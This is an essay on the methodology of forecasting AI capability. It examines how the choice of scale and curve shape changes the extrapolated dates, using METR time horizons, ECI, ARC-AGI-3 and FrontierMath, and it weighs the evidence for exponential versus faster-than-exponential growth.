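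Suppose the recorded times are right for tasks at GPT-4's level but half as long as they should be for tasks at Claude Opus 4.5's level. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would then be 640 minutes. The two models would be 7.5 doublings apart instead of 6.5, and the doubling time would fall from 151 to 131 days. If the times for still longer tasks need the same correction, the crossover date for a working month moves from December 2027 to the end of April 2027. Cunningham's concern above is the opposite, that METR overestimated the times for long tasks and made progress look too fast. Both errors could exist, and nobody can tell which is larger without measured times for the long tasks.

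### Comparing AI with people directly

METR's human testers often failed, so their success rate can also be plotted against task length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares AI systems with this human curve instead of requiring a fixed 50% success rate. The human-relative horizon is the task length up to which an AI system succeeds more often than the testers did.

The author's main argument is that people don't meet the usual standard themselves. METR's fitted human curve reaches 50% success at 98 minutes, while GPT-5's reaches it at 137. Extended to one-month tasks, the human curve gives a success rate of about 3%, so the author sees no reason to require 50% or 80% from "human-level" AI. (The 3% matches a month of 730 clock hours. For 167 working hours, the same curve gives about 7%.)

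Professionals do routinely finish projects that take months, but the author argues that such projects may consist of many fairly easy steps, whereas METR's tasks may get harder as well as longer. A one-month task on METR's scale could be more like proving a difficult theorem. This also makes the no-limit level, an infinite 50% horizon, a stricter standard than beating people at every task length. To reach it, an AI system's success rate would have to stop falling with task length altogether, rather than just stay above people's.

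To find the crossing point, write each success curve in log-odds, where d is the task length in minutes:

log-odds of success = u − s × log2(d)

Here u is the log-odds on a one-minute task, and s is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. Setting the AI curve equal to the human curve and solving for d gives

log2(d) = (u_AI − u_human) / (s_AI − s_human)

For METR's testers, u is 2.55 and s is 0.39. For GPT-5, u is 4.1 and s is 0.58. GPT-5's curve starts higher but falls faster, and the two curves cross after 1.55/0.19 ≈ 8.2 doublings from one minute. With unrounded values, the author gets 269 minutes, so GPT-5 is more reliable than the testers on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours and less reliable on longer ones.

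The author found that this human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. If both continue to grow exponentially, the human-relative horizon will reach one month in December 2026 and the 50% horizon in November 2030.

METR's first result for Claude Opus 4.5 raised the human-relative horizon to 444 billion minutes, or about 844,000 years. The previous best model in the analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had reached 440 minutes.

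The jump occurred because the two curves had become almost parallel. Claude Opus 4.5's s was 0.40, against 0.38 for the testers in this comparison, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 289 minutes at the time implies a u of about 3.27, which is 0.72 above the human value. Keeping that lead fixed and changing only the difference between the slopes gives these crossing points:

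| Difference in s | Doublings from one minute | Crossing point, clock time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14.4 | 15 days |
| 0.04 | 18 | 6 months |
| 0.03 | 24 | 32 years |
| 0.02 | 36 | 131,000 years |
| 0 | – | The curves never cross |

Even rounding changes the result substantially. The author gives the human slope as 0.39 in one place and 0.38 in another. Using 0.39 would reduce the difference from 0.02 to 0.01 and raise the number of doublings from 36 to 72.

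METR's later measurements of Claude Opus 4.5 show the same instability. If its 50% and 80% horizons are 320 and 42 minutes, s is about 0.47 and u about 3.94. The crossing point with the old human curve then falls to between 500 and 1,800 hours, depending on how one rounds the human slope, even though the model is the same and its 50% horizon changed by only 11%.

The author warns against taking the 444 billion minutes literally, because small errors have large effects and both success rates are close to zero at that length. On the fitted curves, AI and people would each succeed about five times in a million attempts. The human curve is also an extrapolation, since METR's testers had attempted few tasks longer than a day.

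METR has also played down its testers' success rates because it didn't give them strong enough incentives to finish long tasks. The author therefore tried a stronger human curve, which keeps the same success rate on one-minute tasks but raises the rate on 16-hour tasks from 22% to 50%. Claude Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon then drops to 35.9 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4 minutes. With the rounded values above, raising the human rate to 80% would reduce Claude's horizon to about six minutes.

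The author's projected date for AI to beat people at every task length changes far less. It is September 2026 using the actual performance of METR's testers, December 2026 assuming people succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, and April 2027 assuming they succeed on 80%. These dates come from fitting a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date, to data up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Close to that date, the curve is so steep that even an enormous change in the horizon takes little time.

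All three dates depend on the hyperbola, so the small differences between them make the forecast look more certain than it is. The author also extrapolated the AI slope alone, using OpenAI's models, to estimate when it would match the testers' slope. That gave a date around 2029 with wide error bounds, but the author trusts it less because the slope varies so much from model to model.

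## Choosing a linear, logarithmic or bounded scale

Switching from a logarithmic to a linear scale can move the forecast date by 80 years, even with the same metric, measurements and human reference level. GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes. A straight line through these two points reaches a working month of 167 hours in December 2027 on a logarithmic scale and in August 2108 on a linear one. The linear date is so much later because the horizon grew by less than two hours a year between the two releases, and Claude Opus 4.5 was still 162 hours short of a working month.

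Switching the chart between a linear and a logarithmic axis changes neither date. The 2027 line curves upward on a linear axis and the 2108 line flattens on a logarithmic one, but each still crosses 167 hours at the same date as before. The dates differ because the 2027 extrapolation assumes the same number of doublings every year, while the 2108 extrapolation assumes the same number of extra minutes every year.

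Later measurements favor the logarithmic trend over the linear one. METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours in June 2026. The logarithmic trend reaches that level in early May 2026, about a month early, and the linear trend reaches it in December 2028, two and a half years late. METR's higher estimates for the same model would make both trends too slow.

The logarithmic scale does less well in the same comparison made earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. A line from GPT-4 through that point predicts a horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 of 178 minutes on a logarithmic scale and 82 minutes on a linear one. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 starts at 170 minutes, so the logarithmic prediction is only just inside it and the linear prediction is far below it.

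Forecasters now mostly use a logarithmic scale for time horizons. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, fits straight lines to the logarithms of METR's 50% and 80% horizons and extends them to a working day, week, month and year. It also fits the trend using only models from before coding agents took off, then compares the predictions with later models' horizons, which is a good way to test a scale. Its error bands come from resampling the models 10,000 times, but every resample uses logarithms, so the bands don't account for the possibility that the logarithmic scale is wrong.

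### How the scale weights the data

A line through two points fits them perfectly on any scale. With three or more points, the scale also determines how much each point counts, because least squares minimizes squared distances from the line. On a linear scale, a 10% error is 32 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.35 minutes for GPT-4, so after squaring it counts about 8,400 times as much for Claude Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, a 10% error is 0.14 doublings for either model, so it counts equally for both.

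Adding Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the two-point example shows how much this matters:

| Curve | Distances measured in | Working month reached |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Doublings | February 2028 |
| Exponential | Minutes | June 2027 |
| Straight line in minutes | Minutes | March 2124 |

The two exponential curves are fitted to the same three models, but their extrapolated dates are eight months apart. When errors are measured in minutes, GPT-4 barely affects the fit. The curve puts GPT-4's horizon at about 46 seconds, less than a quarter of the measured value, but that error is only 2.7 minutes before squaring. The doubling time therefore depends almost entirely on the rapid progress between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and is 113 days instead of 155.

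More seriously, the straight line in minutes gives GPT-4 a horizon of minus 26 minutes, which is impossible. A fit in logarithms can't give a negative horizon, since every logarithm corresponds to a positive time.

The measurement errors are another reason to use logarithms. In METR's January 2026 table, the 95% interval for GPT-4 runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The second interval is about a hundred times wider in minutes, but in both intervals the upper end is about 4.3 times the lower end. Ordinary least squares works best when the points are about equally uncertain, as these are on a logarithmic scale.

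### Why the ranking survives and the date doesn't

A rescaling is order-preserving if a higher value always stays higher. Taking logarithms or square roots of positive numbers is order-preserving, so it keeps the ranking of AI systems the same, but it usually changes the crossover date.

Suppose a metric has the value m₁ at time t₁ and the higher value m₂ at time t₂, and write g for the rescaling. A line that is straight on the new scale reaches the human reference level H at

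t* = t₂ + (t₂ − t₁) × (g(H) − g(m₂)) / (g(m₂) − g(m₁))

The fraction is the distance still to go, divided by the distance already covered. For the two-point example it has these values:

| Scale | Distance to go ÷ distance covered | Crossover date |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 30.6 | August 2108 |
| Square root of minutes | 5.1 | October 2039 |
| Logarithm of minutes | 0.76 | December 2027 |

The ranking of the models doesn't rule out a square-root scale, although nobody proposes to forecast AI with one. A forecaster could get any date after November 2025 by choosing a suitable g, because the ranking only fixes the order of g(m₁), g(m₂) and g(H). The distance between g(m₂) and g(H) can be as small or as large as the forecaster likes.

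Only some rescalings leave the extrapolated dates unchanged. Multiplying every value by a positive constant and adding another constant does, because it multiplies both distances by the same factor and so doesn't change the fraction. Forecasters can therefore measure the horizon in hours instead of minutes and get the same dates.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that researchers often select a metric because it ranks models correctly, without requiring the size of a difference to mean anything. They also show that a bounded metric, such as a success rate, often has a close relative without an upper limit. Take a task of n independent steps, each of which fails with probability ε. The chance of completing the whole task is (1 − ε)^n, so the longest task that succeeds with probability q has

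n = log(q) / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log(q) / ε

steps, where the logarithms are natural ones. At q = 0.5, a step success rate of 99% gives a horizon of 69 steps. A rate of 99.5% gives 138 steps, and 99.9% gives 693. On a chart of step success, a model that improves from 99% to 99.9% seems to have almost stopped progressing. On a chart of horizons, it has improved tenfold.

In real tasks, an agent can often notice and correct an earlier mistake, but the example still shows why the right scale depends on the use. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right within that interval, so the benefit is capped when accuracy reaches 100%. The other wants to hand over longer and longer tasks, so the benefit has no such ceiling.

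### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Measurement theorists distinguish scales by which comparisons are meaningful. An ordinal scale gives only the order, as finishing places in a race do. On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the quantity, but the zero is arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense, as it does for length, time and money.

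A claim about steady progress needs at least an interval scale, because "steady" means equal gains in equal times. A claim about doubling needs a ratio scale, which has a natural zero. The ECI has no natural zero, so its percentage growth is meaningless. A rise from 150 to 164 is a 9% increase, but if Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the same rise would be from 50 to 64, a 28% increase.

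Claims that progress has sped up also need an interval scale. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Suppose the index gained 10 points in the year before the change and 19 in the year after. Rescaling it to halve every difference above the October 2025 score would keep the models in the same order but reduce the 19 points to 9.5, and the acceleration would disappear.

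METR may be right, but its result assumes that a point at the top of Anthropic's index is worth about as much as a point lower down, and the 95% interval doesn't account for uncertainty about that assumption. METR gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for its overall estimate, and notes that the index, which measures tasks that are easy to check, may exaggerate the real improvement.

### Linear and exponential at the same time

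The ECI and METR's time horizon show that the same progress can be both linear and exponential. At Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year, the best ECI score rises in a straight line. The rule of thumb that Naam cites, five ECI points to one doubling of the 80% horizon, can be written as

log₂(80% horizon) = c + ECI / 5

where c is a constant. Fourteen points a year are then 2.8 doublings, so the 80% horizon doubles every 4.3 months and grows about sevenfold in a year. A reader who sees only the ECI chart may conclude that progress is steady, and one who sees the horizons on a linear axis may conclude that it is exploding. Both are looking at the same models improving at the same rate.

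The two metrics also give the same crossover date if the forecaster converts the human reference level along with the measurements. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at four hours. A horizon of one working month is 5.4 doublings longer, or 27 ECI points. At 14 points a year, closing that gap takes 23 months in either metric.

The conversion is only a rule of thumb, though. The wait would be about 18 months if a doubling took four ECI points, and about 28 months if it took six. The relation also comes from models with horizons much shorter than a working month, and it might not hold for longer horizons.

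### The objection that capability has no good scale

A more general objection, which appeared in August 2026, is that AI capability has no good y-axis. Forecasters would like a scale on which every unit means the same increase in capability, but according to this argument, no available metric provides one.

Comparing models by test score assumes that the score reflects what the test measures, and that what the test measures reflects what people care about. If both relationships are positive, the model with the higher score is probably better. The scores show how much better only if both relationships are almost exactly linear. Someone who goes from 40 to 80 words a minute on a typing test types twice as fast, but isn't therefore twice as good a writer.

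The ECI's spacing comes partly from its statistical model, which assumes that the success rate on every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve as capability rises. A different curve might fit the scores equally well and space the models differently. The spacing also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Researchers design benchmarks to separate the models that exist at the time, and many newer benchmarks test reasoning in mathematics and coding, where newer models are especially strong. This could make progress since 2024 look faster than it was. METR's chart might have the same problem, since its longer tasks may separate models more sharply than its very short ones.

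For time horizons, the objection is that the human time needed for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty. If so, the horizon of a steadily improving AI system will grow exponentially because of how long people take on harder tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task difficulty from AI results on several benchmarks, supports part of this. It finds that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time, and it independently estimates a doubling time of about six months.

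Treating minutes as units of capability also has an odd consequence. On a linear scale, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, from about five hours to about 12, was larger than all previous progress in AI. Any exponential curve has this property, because each doubling adds as much as everything before it.

Forecasters don't need a scale of general capability if they measure AI progress in hours of human labor. METR (2026) describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labor that AI can replace at a 50% success rate. Time is a ratio scale, so eight hours of labor is twice as much as four, and an employer pays about twice as much for it. Forecasters can therefore ask whether AI will be able to do tasks that take people 167 hours, even if "twice as capable" has no meaning.

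Money is also a ratio scale, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's proposal to use it to measure an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. AI is cheaper below that budget and people are cheaper above it. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% of extra speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

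A ratio scale doesn't determine which line a forecaster should fit. An expenditure horizon of $0 has no logarithm, so a doubling time can't be calculated from it. The dollar values also depend on prices. METR assumed $150 an hour for human work, and a lower wage would make people more competitive and shorten AI's horizon even if the models didn't change.

The reply also points out that ECI scores predict METR's horizons fairly well, which would be surprising if both metrics were arbitrary. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely heavily on tasks that a program can score and could share the same distortion. Still, the objection seems to weaken claims such as "AI has become ten times more capable" more than it weakens crossover dates. A crossover is an observable event, so forecasters can compare scales by how well each predicts later measurements. It is still unclear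 whether a 167-hour horizon on METR's tasks would amount to human-level AI.

### How difficulty rises with human time

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested in October 2026 whether every doubling of human time is equally hard for AI. Like Moss, they used an item response model:

log-odds of success = α − βθ

where α depends on the AI system's ability, θ is the difficulty of the task and β is the same for all systems. On average, θ equals f(log₂ t), where t is the human time. METR's approach amounts to assuming that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian only require that f never falls, and let the data determine its shape.

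The fitted curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so systems with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons have similar chances of success on tasks of every length.

To check that the bent curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted the model to about four fifths of METR's 79 task families and predicted the results on the rest. The model did better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems fell outside METR's 95% intervals. In March 2026, METR had not yet explored models in which difficulty for AI differs from human time, and thought that such changes probably wouldn't move its results outside those intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so METR was right about those.

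The paper's most surprising result is that its ability scores, after scaling and shifting by constants, are almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The scores match METR's horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons do. METR's chart may therefore track ability well but have slightly wrong time labels.

In the two-point example, nearly half of the doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 lie in the flat range, so they may have taken little real progress. But if METR's values behave like ability scores, the two models are about as far apart as the chart shows, and the main uncertainty is how much ability a 167-hour task requires.

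METR's longest task in this suite takes people 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that f could become flat or steep again beyond that. Data from shorter tasks would not show either change. Going from 30 to 167 hours takes about 2.5 doublings, or 375 days at the example's doubling time. If difficulty rose half as much with each doubling in that range, the crossover date would move from December 2027 to June 2027. If it rose twice as much, the date would move to December 2028.

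Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. Their model doesn't use release dates, so the near-straight line of ability against time is an empirical finding. They also assume that METR's tasks are representative and that its human times are accurate. Other critics dispute both assumptions.

### Percentage scores

Many benchmarks report the percentage of problems solved. A straight line through these scores on a linear scale rises by the same number of percentage points every year, so it eventually passes 100%.

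The economist Robin Hanson made a forecast of this kind in 2012. According to *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), he asked AI experts how far the previous 20 years had brought AI toward human-level capabilities, and extrapolated their answers to a date a century or more away. If 20 years covered a tenth of the way, the remaining nine tenths would take 180 years at the same pace. Any answer below a sixth puts human-level AI more than a century away.

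The result depends on the experts' percentages being evenly spaced, and nothing guarantees that. If the pace instead doubles every 20 years, the same answer of one tenth leaves only 49 years to go, rather than 180. We can't tell from the experts' answers which figure is right, because they were estimating how far AI has come and not whether the pace is changing.

Erdil argues that simple extrapolation works best for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. When scores are close to zero, a linear extrapolation can put success decades or centuries away, but benchmark scores have repeatedly not risen linearly.

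The logit scale replaces a percentage p with its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 60% is a distance of 0.4, while going from 89% to 99% is a distance of 2.5. A straight line on the logit scale is an S-shaped curve in percentages, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Fogelson and colleagues give a reason to expect a similar curve over time: benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of training compute, and that logarithm has risen steadily because developers have increased compute exponentially.

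#### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can work out unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs it, the best AI score was 0.50% at the benchmark's release in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. A forecaster who had drawn a straight line through the March and July scores would have predicted these dates for 62.7%:

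| Scale of the straight line | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Linear | Early December 2026 |
| Logit | 30 August 2026 |
| Logarithmic | 15 August 2026 |
| Actual date | 3 September 2026 |

The linear forecast was three months late and the logit forecast was four days early. The logarithmic forecast was less than three weeks early, but its line passes 100%, the highest possible score, on 28 August.

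The logit forecast came within four days partly by luck. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that scored 0.50%, had come out in early February, and using its release date instead of the benchmark's would move the logit forecast to mid-September and the linear one to late January 2027. Another bounded scale gives a later date. Fogelson and colleagues derive a different S-shaped curve, the Gompertz curve, from how errors shrink as training compute grows. A straight line on the matching scale, −log(−log p), predicts 62.7% around 9 October, five weeks late.

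How ARC Prize ran the test mattered more than the choice among these scales. The 62.7% comes from its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The logit line doesn't reach 99.9% until February 2027.

#### FrontierMath Tier 4

The logit scale did no better on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025 and later rose to 48%. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Both forecasts extrapolated from the two earlier scores were months too late.

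Getting from 48% to 97.6% should have taken 15% longer than getting from 5% to 48% on the linear scale, and 32% longer on the logit scale. The logit forecast is later here because the logit scale stretches the last few points before 100%. For human reference levels up to about 95%, the same logit line would have given an earlier date than the linear one.

Part of the error may come from a change in the test. The 5% score was on the original 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version with 43 problems, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If some of the original problems were unsolvable or had wrong answers, the early scores were too low, and the jump to 97.6% overstates how fast the models improved.

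A small test is also a poor basis for a logit forecast near 100%. On a test of 43 problems, solving 42 instead of 41 raises the score by 2.3 percentage points. On a linear scale, this gain would take about 5% as long as the rise from 5% to 48%, but on a logit scale it would take 25% as long. Solving all 43 gives an infinite logit, so a logit line never reaches 100%. A forecaster who uses this scale has to set the human reference level below 100%, and near the top that choice largely determines the date.

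#### OpenAI's research tasks

The success rates that OpenAI published for its own research work show how large this effect can be. Straight lines through the two values for two-to-four-hour tasks, 23% in March 2026 and 46% in October, give the following dates:

| Success rate required | Linear scale | Logit scale |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | August 2027 | August 2027 |
| 95% | January 2028 | July 2028 |
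| 99% | February 2028 | June 2029 |
| 100% | February 2028 | Never |

The choice between these two scales makes little difference to the date for an 80% success rate, but it moves the date for 99% by 16 months. The linear dates for high success rates look too early because they imply that agents would eliminate their last, presumably hardest failures as quickly as their easiest ones.

The logit dates are also doubtful. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, a faster rise on the logit scale than for shorter tasks. If both logit lines continued, they would meet at about 87% in December 2027, and after that agents would do better on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. That is hard to believe, so at least one of the lines must bend before then.

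## Choosing the shape of the curve

A forecaster who plots time horizons on a logarithmic scale can fit a straight line, a curve that bends upward because each doubling takes less time than the last, or a curve that flattens out below a ceiling. These shapes can look almost identical over the years with data and still give crossover dates years apart, and a curve with a ceiling may never reach the human reference level.

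### Formulas for the three shapes

Let h₀ be today's horizon and t the time from today. Exponential growth with doubling time T is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T)

The horizon eventually passes every finite level, but it never becomes infinite.

Growth is faster than exponential if the doubling time shrinks. In a simple version, the next doubling takes T, and each later one takes a fraction d less time than the one before. The first n doublings then take

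T × (1 − (1 − d)^n) / d

As n grows, (1 − d)^n approaches zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into a time of T/d. If T is 3.6 months and d is 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, or three years. As a function of time, the horizon is

h(t) = h₀ × (1 − dt/T)^(−a), with a = log 2 / (−log(1 − d))

and the doubling time falls in a straight line, as T − dt. Other faster-than-exponential curves have no such end date. If the logarithm of the horizon grows with the square of time, for example, doublings keep getting shorter but the horizon stays finite.

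A sigmoid has the formula

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness and m is the inflection point, the date at which growth in hours per year is fastest. At the inflection point the horizon is exactly half the ceiling. Long before it, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential.

The table shows how d changes the date, starting from GPT-6 Astra. It assumes a horizon of 40 hours at Astra's release on 3 September 2026, because Faisal cites The Information's report that Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week. It also uses the 3.6-month doubling time from METR's November update.

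| Each doubling takes | One month (167 hours) | One year (2,000 hours) | 125 years (250,000 hours) | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | April 2027 | October 2028 | August 2033 | Never |
| The same time | April 2027 | May 2028 | June 2030 | Never |
| 5% less | April 2027 | March 2028 | July 2029 | September 2032 |
| 10% less | April 2027 | January 2028 | November 2028 | September 2029 |
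| 20% less | March 2027 | September 2027 | January 2028 | March 2028 |

The shape of the curve hardly affects the date for a horizon of one working month, which is only two doublings away, but it moves the date for a 125-year horizon by more than five years. When d is small, the date at which the horizon becomes infinite is the most sensitive, because the time left until then is inversely proportional to d. Reducing d from 10% to 5% delays that date by three years, and reducing it from 2% to 1% delays it by 15.

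### Four curves through the same data

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss tested whether METR's measurements favor one of these shapes. He fitted four versions of an item response model that differ only in how ability changes over time. In the model, average task difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time, so the linear version makes the horizon grow exponentially. The quadratic version adds a term in the square of time. The power law raises time to a fitted exponent, which allows growth faster or slower than exponential. In the saturating version, ability follows a sigmoid curve up to a ceiling.

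Moss compared them with a leave-one-out score, which estimates how well a model predicts observations that it wasn't fitted to. The four scores differed by at most about six points, which Moss considered too little to choose between them. The predicted success probabilities were also almost equally accurate. But at 50% success, the extrapolated dates are far apart:

| Ability over time | Parameters | One month: mean (95% interval) | 125 years: mean (95% interval) |
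|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizon) | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

Switching from the linear to the quadratic version brings the one-month date forward by 10 months and the 125-year date forward by 31 months. Each interval assumes that its own curve is correct. A forecaster who can't choose between the first three curves should therefore expect AI to reach one-month tasks some time between March 2027 and May 2029, and allow some chance that it never will.

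The intervals are also too narrow because Moss treated the human task times as known exactly, which he thought could matter a lot. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, accounting for uncertainty in those times barely changed the doubling time of METR's exponential, but nobody has done this for the curved versions.

The scores were close, but the linear version came last. The power law's exponent also implied faster-than-exponential growth, so Moss found no support for growth slower than exponential. This is weak evidence for some acceleration, and he acknowledges that the choice of a quadratic was somewhat arbitrary.

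Moss also tried a curve with a singularity, a finite date at which it becomes infinite. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses the analyst's initial assumptions, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. For the date of the singularity, the posterior was practically the same as the prior, so any date obtained by fitting such a curve to these data reflects the analyst's assumptions.

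### One change of pace or continuing acceleration

Thomas Kwa of METR objected that Moss had left out the early models. METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019, and Kwa expected most of Moss's curves to fit that longer history badly. He guessed that an exponential and a power law slightly faster than exponential would fit the whole period best. METR had made a similar comparison in 2025, using models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

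That result rules out less than it seems to. In an ordinary hyperbola, the horizon is inversely proportional to the time left until it becomes infinite, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before (a d of 50% in the formula above). A d of 5% gives a much gentler curve.

Moss accepted the suggestion and refitted all four versions to METR's old and new data combined. The scores were even closer, within about three points of each other, and the exponential still came last. But the combined data had a visible kink where growth sped up, and no single smooth curve followed it well. Moss thought two straight lines meeting around the release of OpenAI's o1, in late 2024, would look better, but he didn't fit them. He preferred to forecast from the newer data alone.

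A kink and a steady acceleration are easy to confuse. The table compares three curves by how many months each takes to get from GPT-2's horizon of two seconds to the horizons of five later models. It uses Lee's figure of 40 minutes for o1 and, again, 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The single exponential joins GPT-2 to Astra, and the pair of exponentials also passes through o1. The accelerating curve's first doubling takes eight months, and each later doubling takes 5% less time than the one before.

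| | Actual months after GPT-2 | One exponential | Two exponentials, meeting at o1 | Each doubling 5% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49 | 38 | 46 | 47 |
| o1 | 70 | 57 | 70 | 65 |
| o3 | 74 | 66 | 75 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81 | 74 | 80 | 79 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91 | 91 | 91 | 90 |
| **125-year horizon** | – | July 2032 | May 2030 | May 2029 |
| **Infinite horizon** | – | Never | Never | June 2032 |

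The single exponential places the models in between up to 13 months too early. The other two curves stay within five months of every model, and both end with a doubling time of about 3.5 months, close to METR's latest figure. But only one of them ever reaches an infinite horizon, which it does in 2032.

These horizons come from different versions of METR's task suite, which makes the kink harder to interpret. When METR expanded the suite in January 2026, it didn't remeasure any models from before 2023, and it warned that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. The new tasks can't fully explain the kink, though. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report had already mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months since 2024, although only six data points supported it.

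*METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the old trend. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets, because spending on it can grow faster than the total budget only while it is a small share. If the doubling time had returned to seven months when Astra came out, the time horizon would reach a working month in November 2027 instead of April, and 125 years in January 2034 instead of June 2030. METR's November 2026 update shows no such slowdown so far.

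### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

The main theoretical argument is that if a fully general AI system would have an infinite horizon, growth must become faster than exponential before such a system exists.

This argument does not establish when the acceleration would start. The horizon could keep doubling at a constant rate until it reaches tasks that take a century and only then start doubling faster, or the doublings could have begun to speed up in 2024. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for this, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which plays much the same role as 1 − d in the formula above. METR warns that the model is highly sensitive to this parameter and that there is little data to set it. Changing it alone can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

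One forecast of this kind is now old enough to check. In August 2025, tdo reported in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. β-redex replied that this was strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027*, which put the horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. No model came close that year, and Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. But Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the forecast was only a few months early.

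The lead has probably grown since then. Naam writes that in the original scenario, AI would by now be doing tasks that take months. He also cites Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, who estimates that the most powerful available models can do tasks that take 30 to 40 hours. Going from 35 hours to one working month takes 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at the current pace. So *AI 2027*'s line was too steep, but by much less than β-redex had reason to think in 2025.

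The other argument is that AI is beginning to speed up its own development, so the doubling time could keep shrinking as better models shorten the wait for the next ones. The main evidence is METR's report on Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that the company's faster progress since October 2025 did not come from faster growth in training compute, and attributed most of it to AI. Employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. However, they said this in informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge their own productivity. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

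*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that the acceleration was a one-time step up with Mythos and that the rate of progress stayed the same. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes this argument hard to maintain and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Even a definite 1.9-fold speed-up doesn't determine the shape of the curve. Suppose the doubling time of the horizon had fallen by the same factor in a year, from 6.8 to 3.6 months. If it kept falling by 3.2 months a year, d would be 27% and the horizon would become infinite in just over a year. If the fall happened only once, growth would be exponential again at the faster rate. The working-month date would still be in 2027, but the horizon would never become infinite. Alarming extrapolations from the report assume that the doubling time keeps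 falling. METR's public chart gives little support for this, since Faisal puts the doubling time at roughly four months before the November update and 3.6 months after it.

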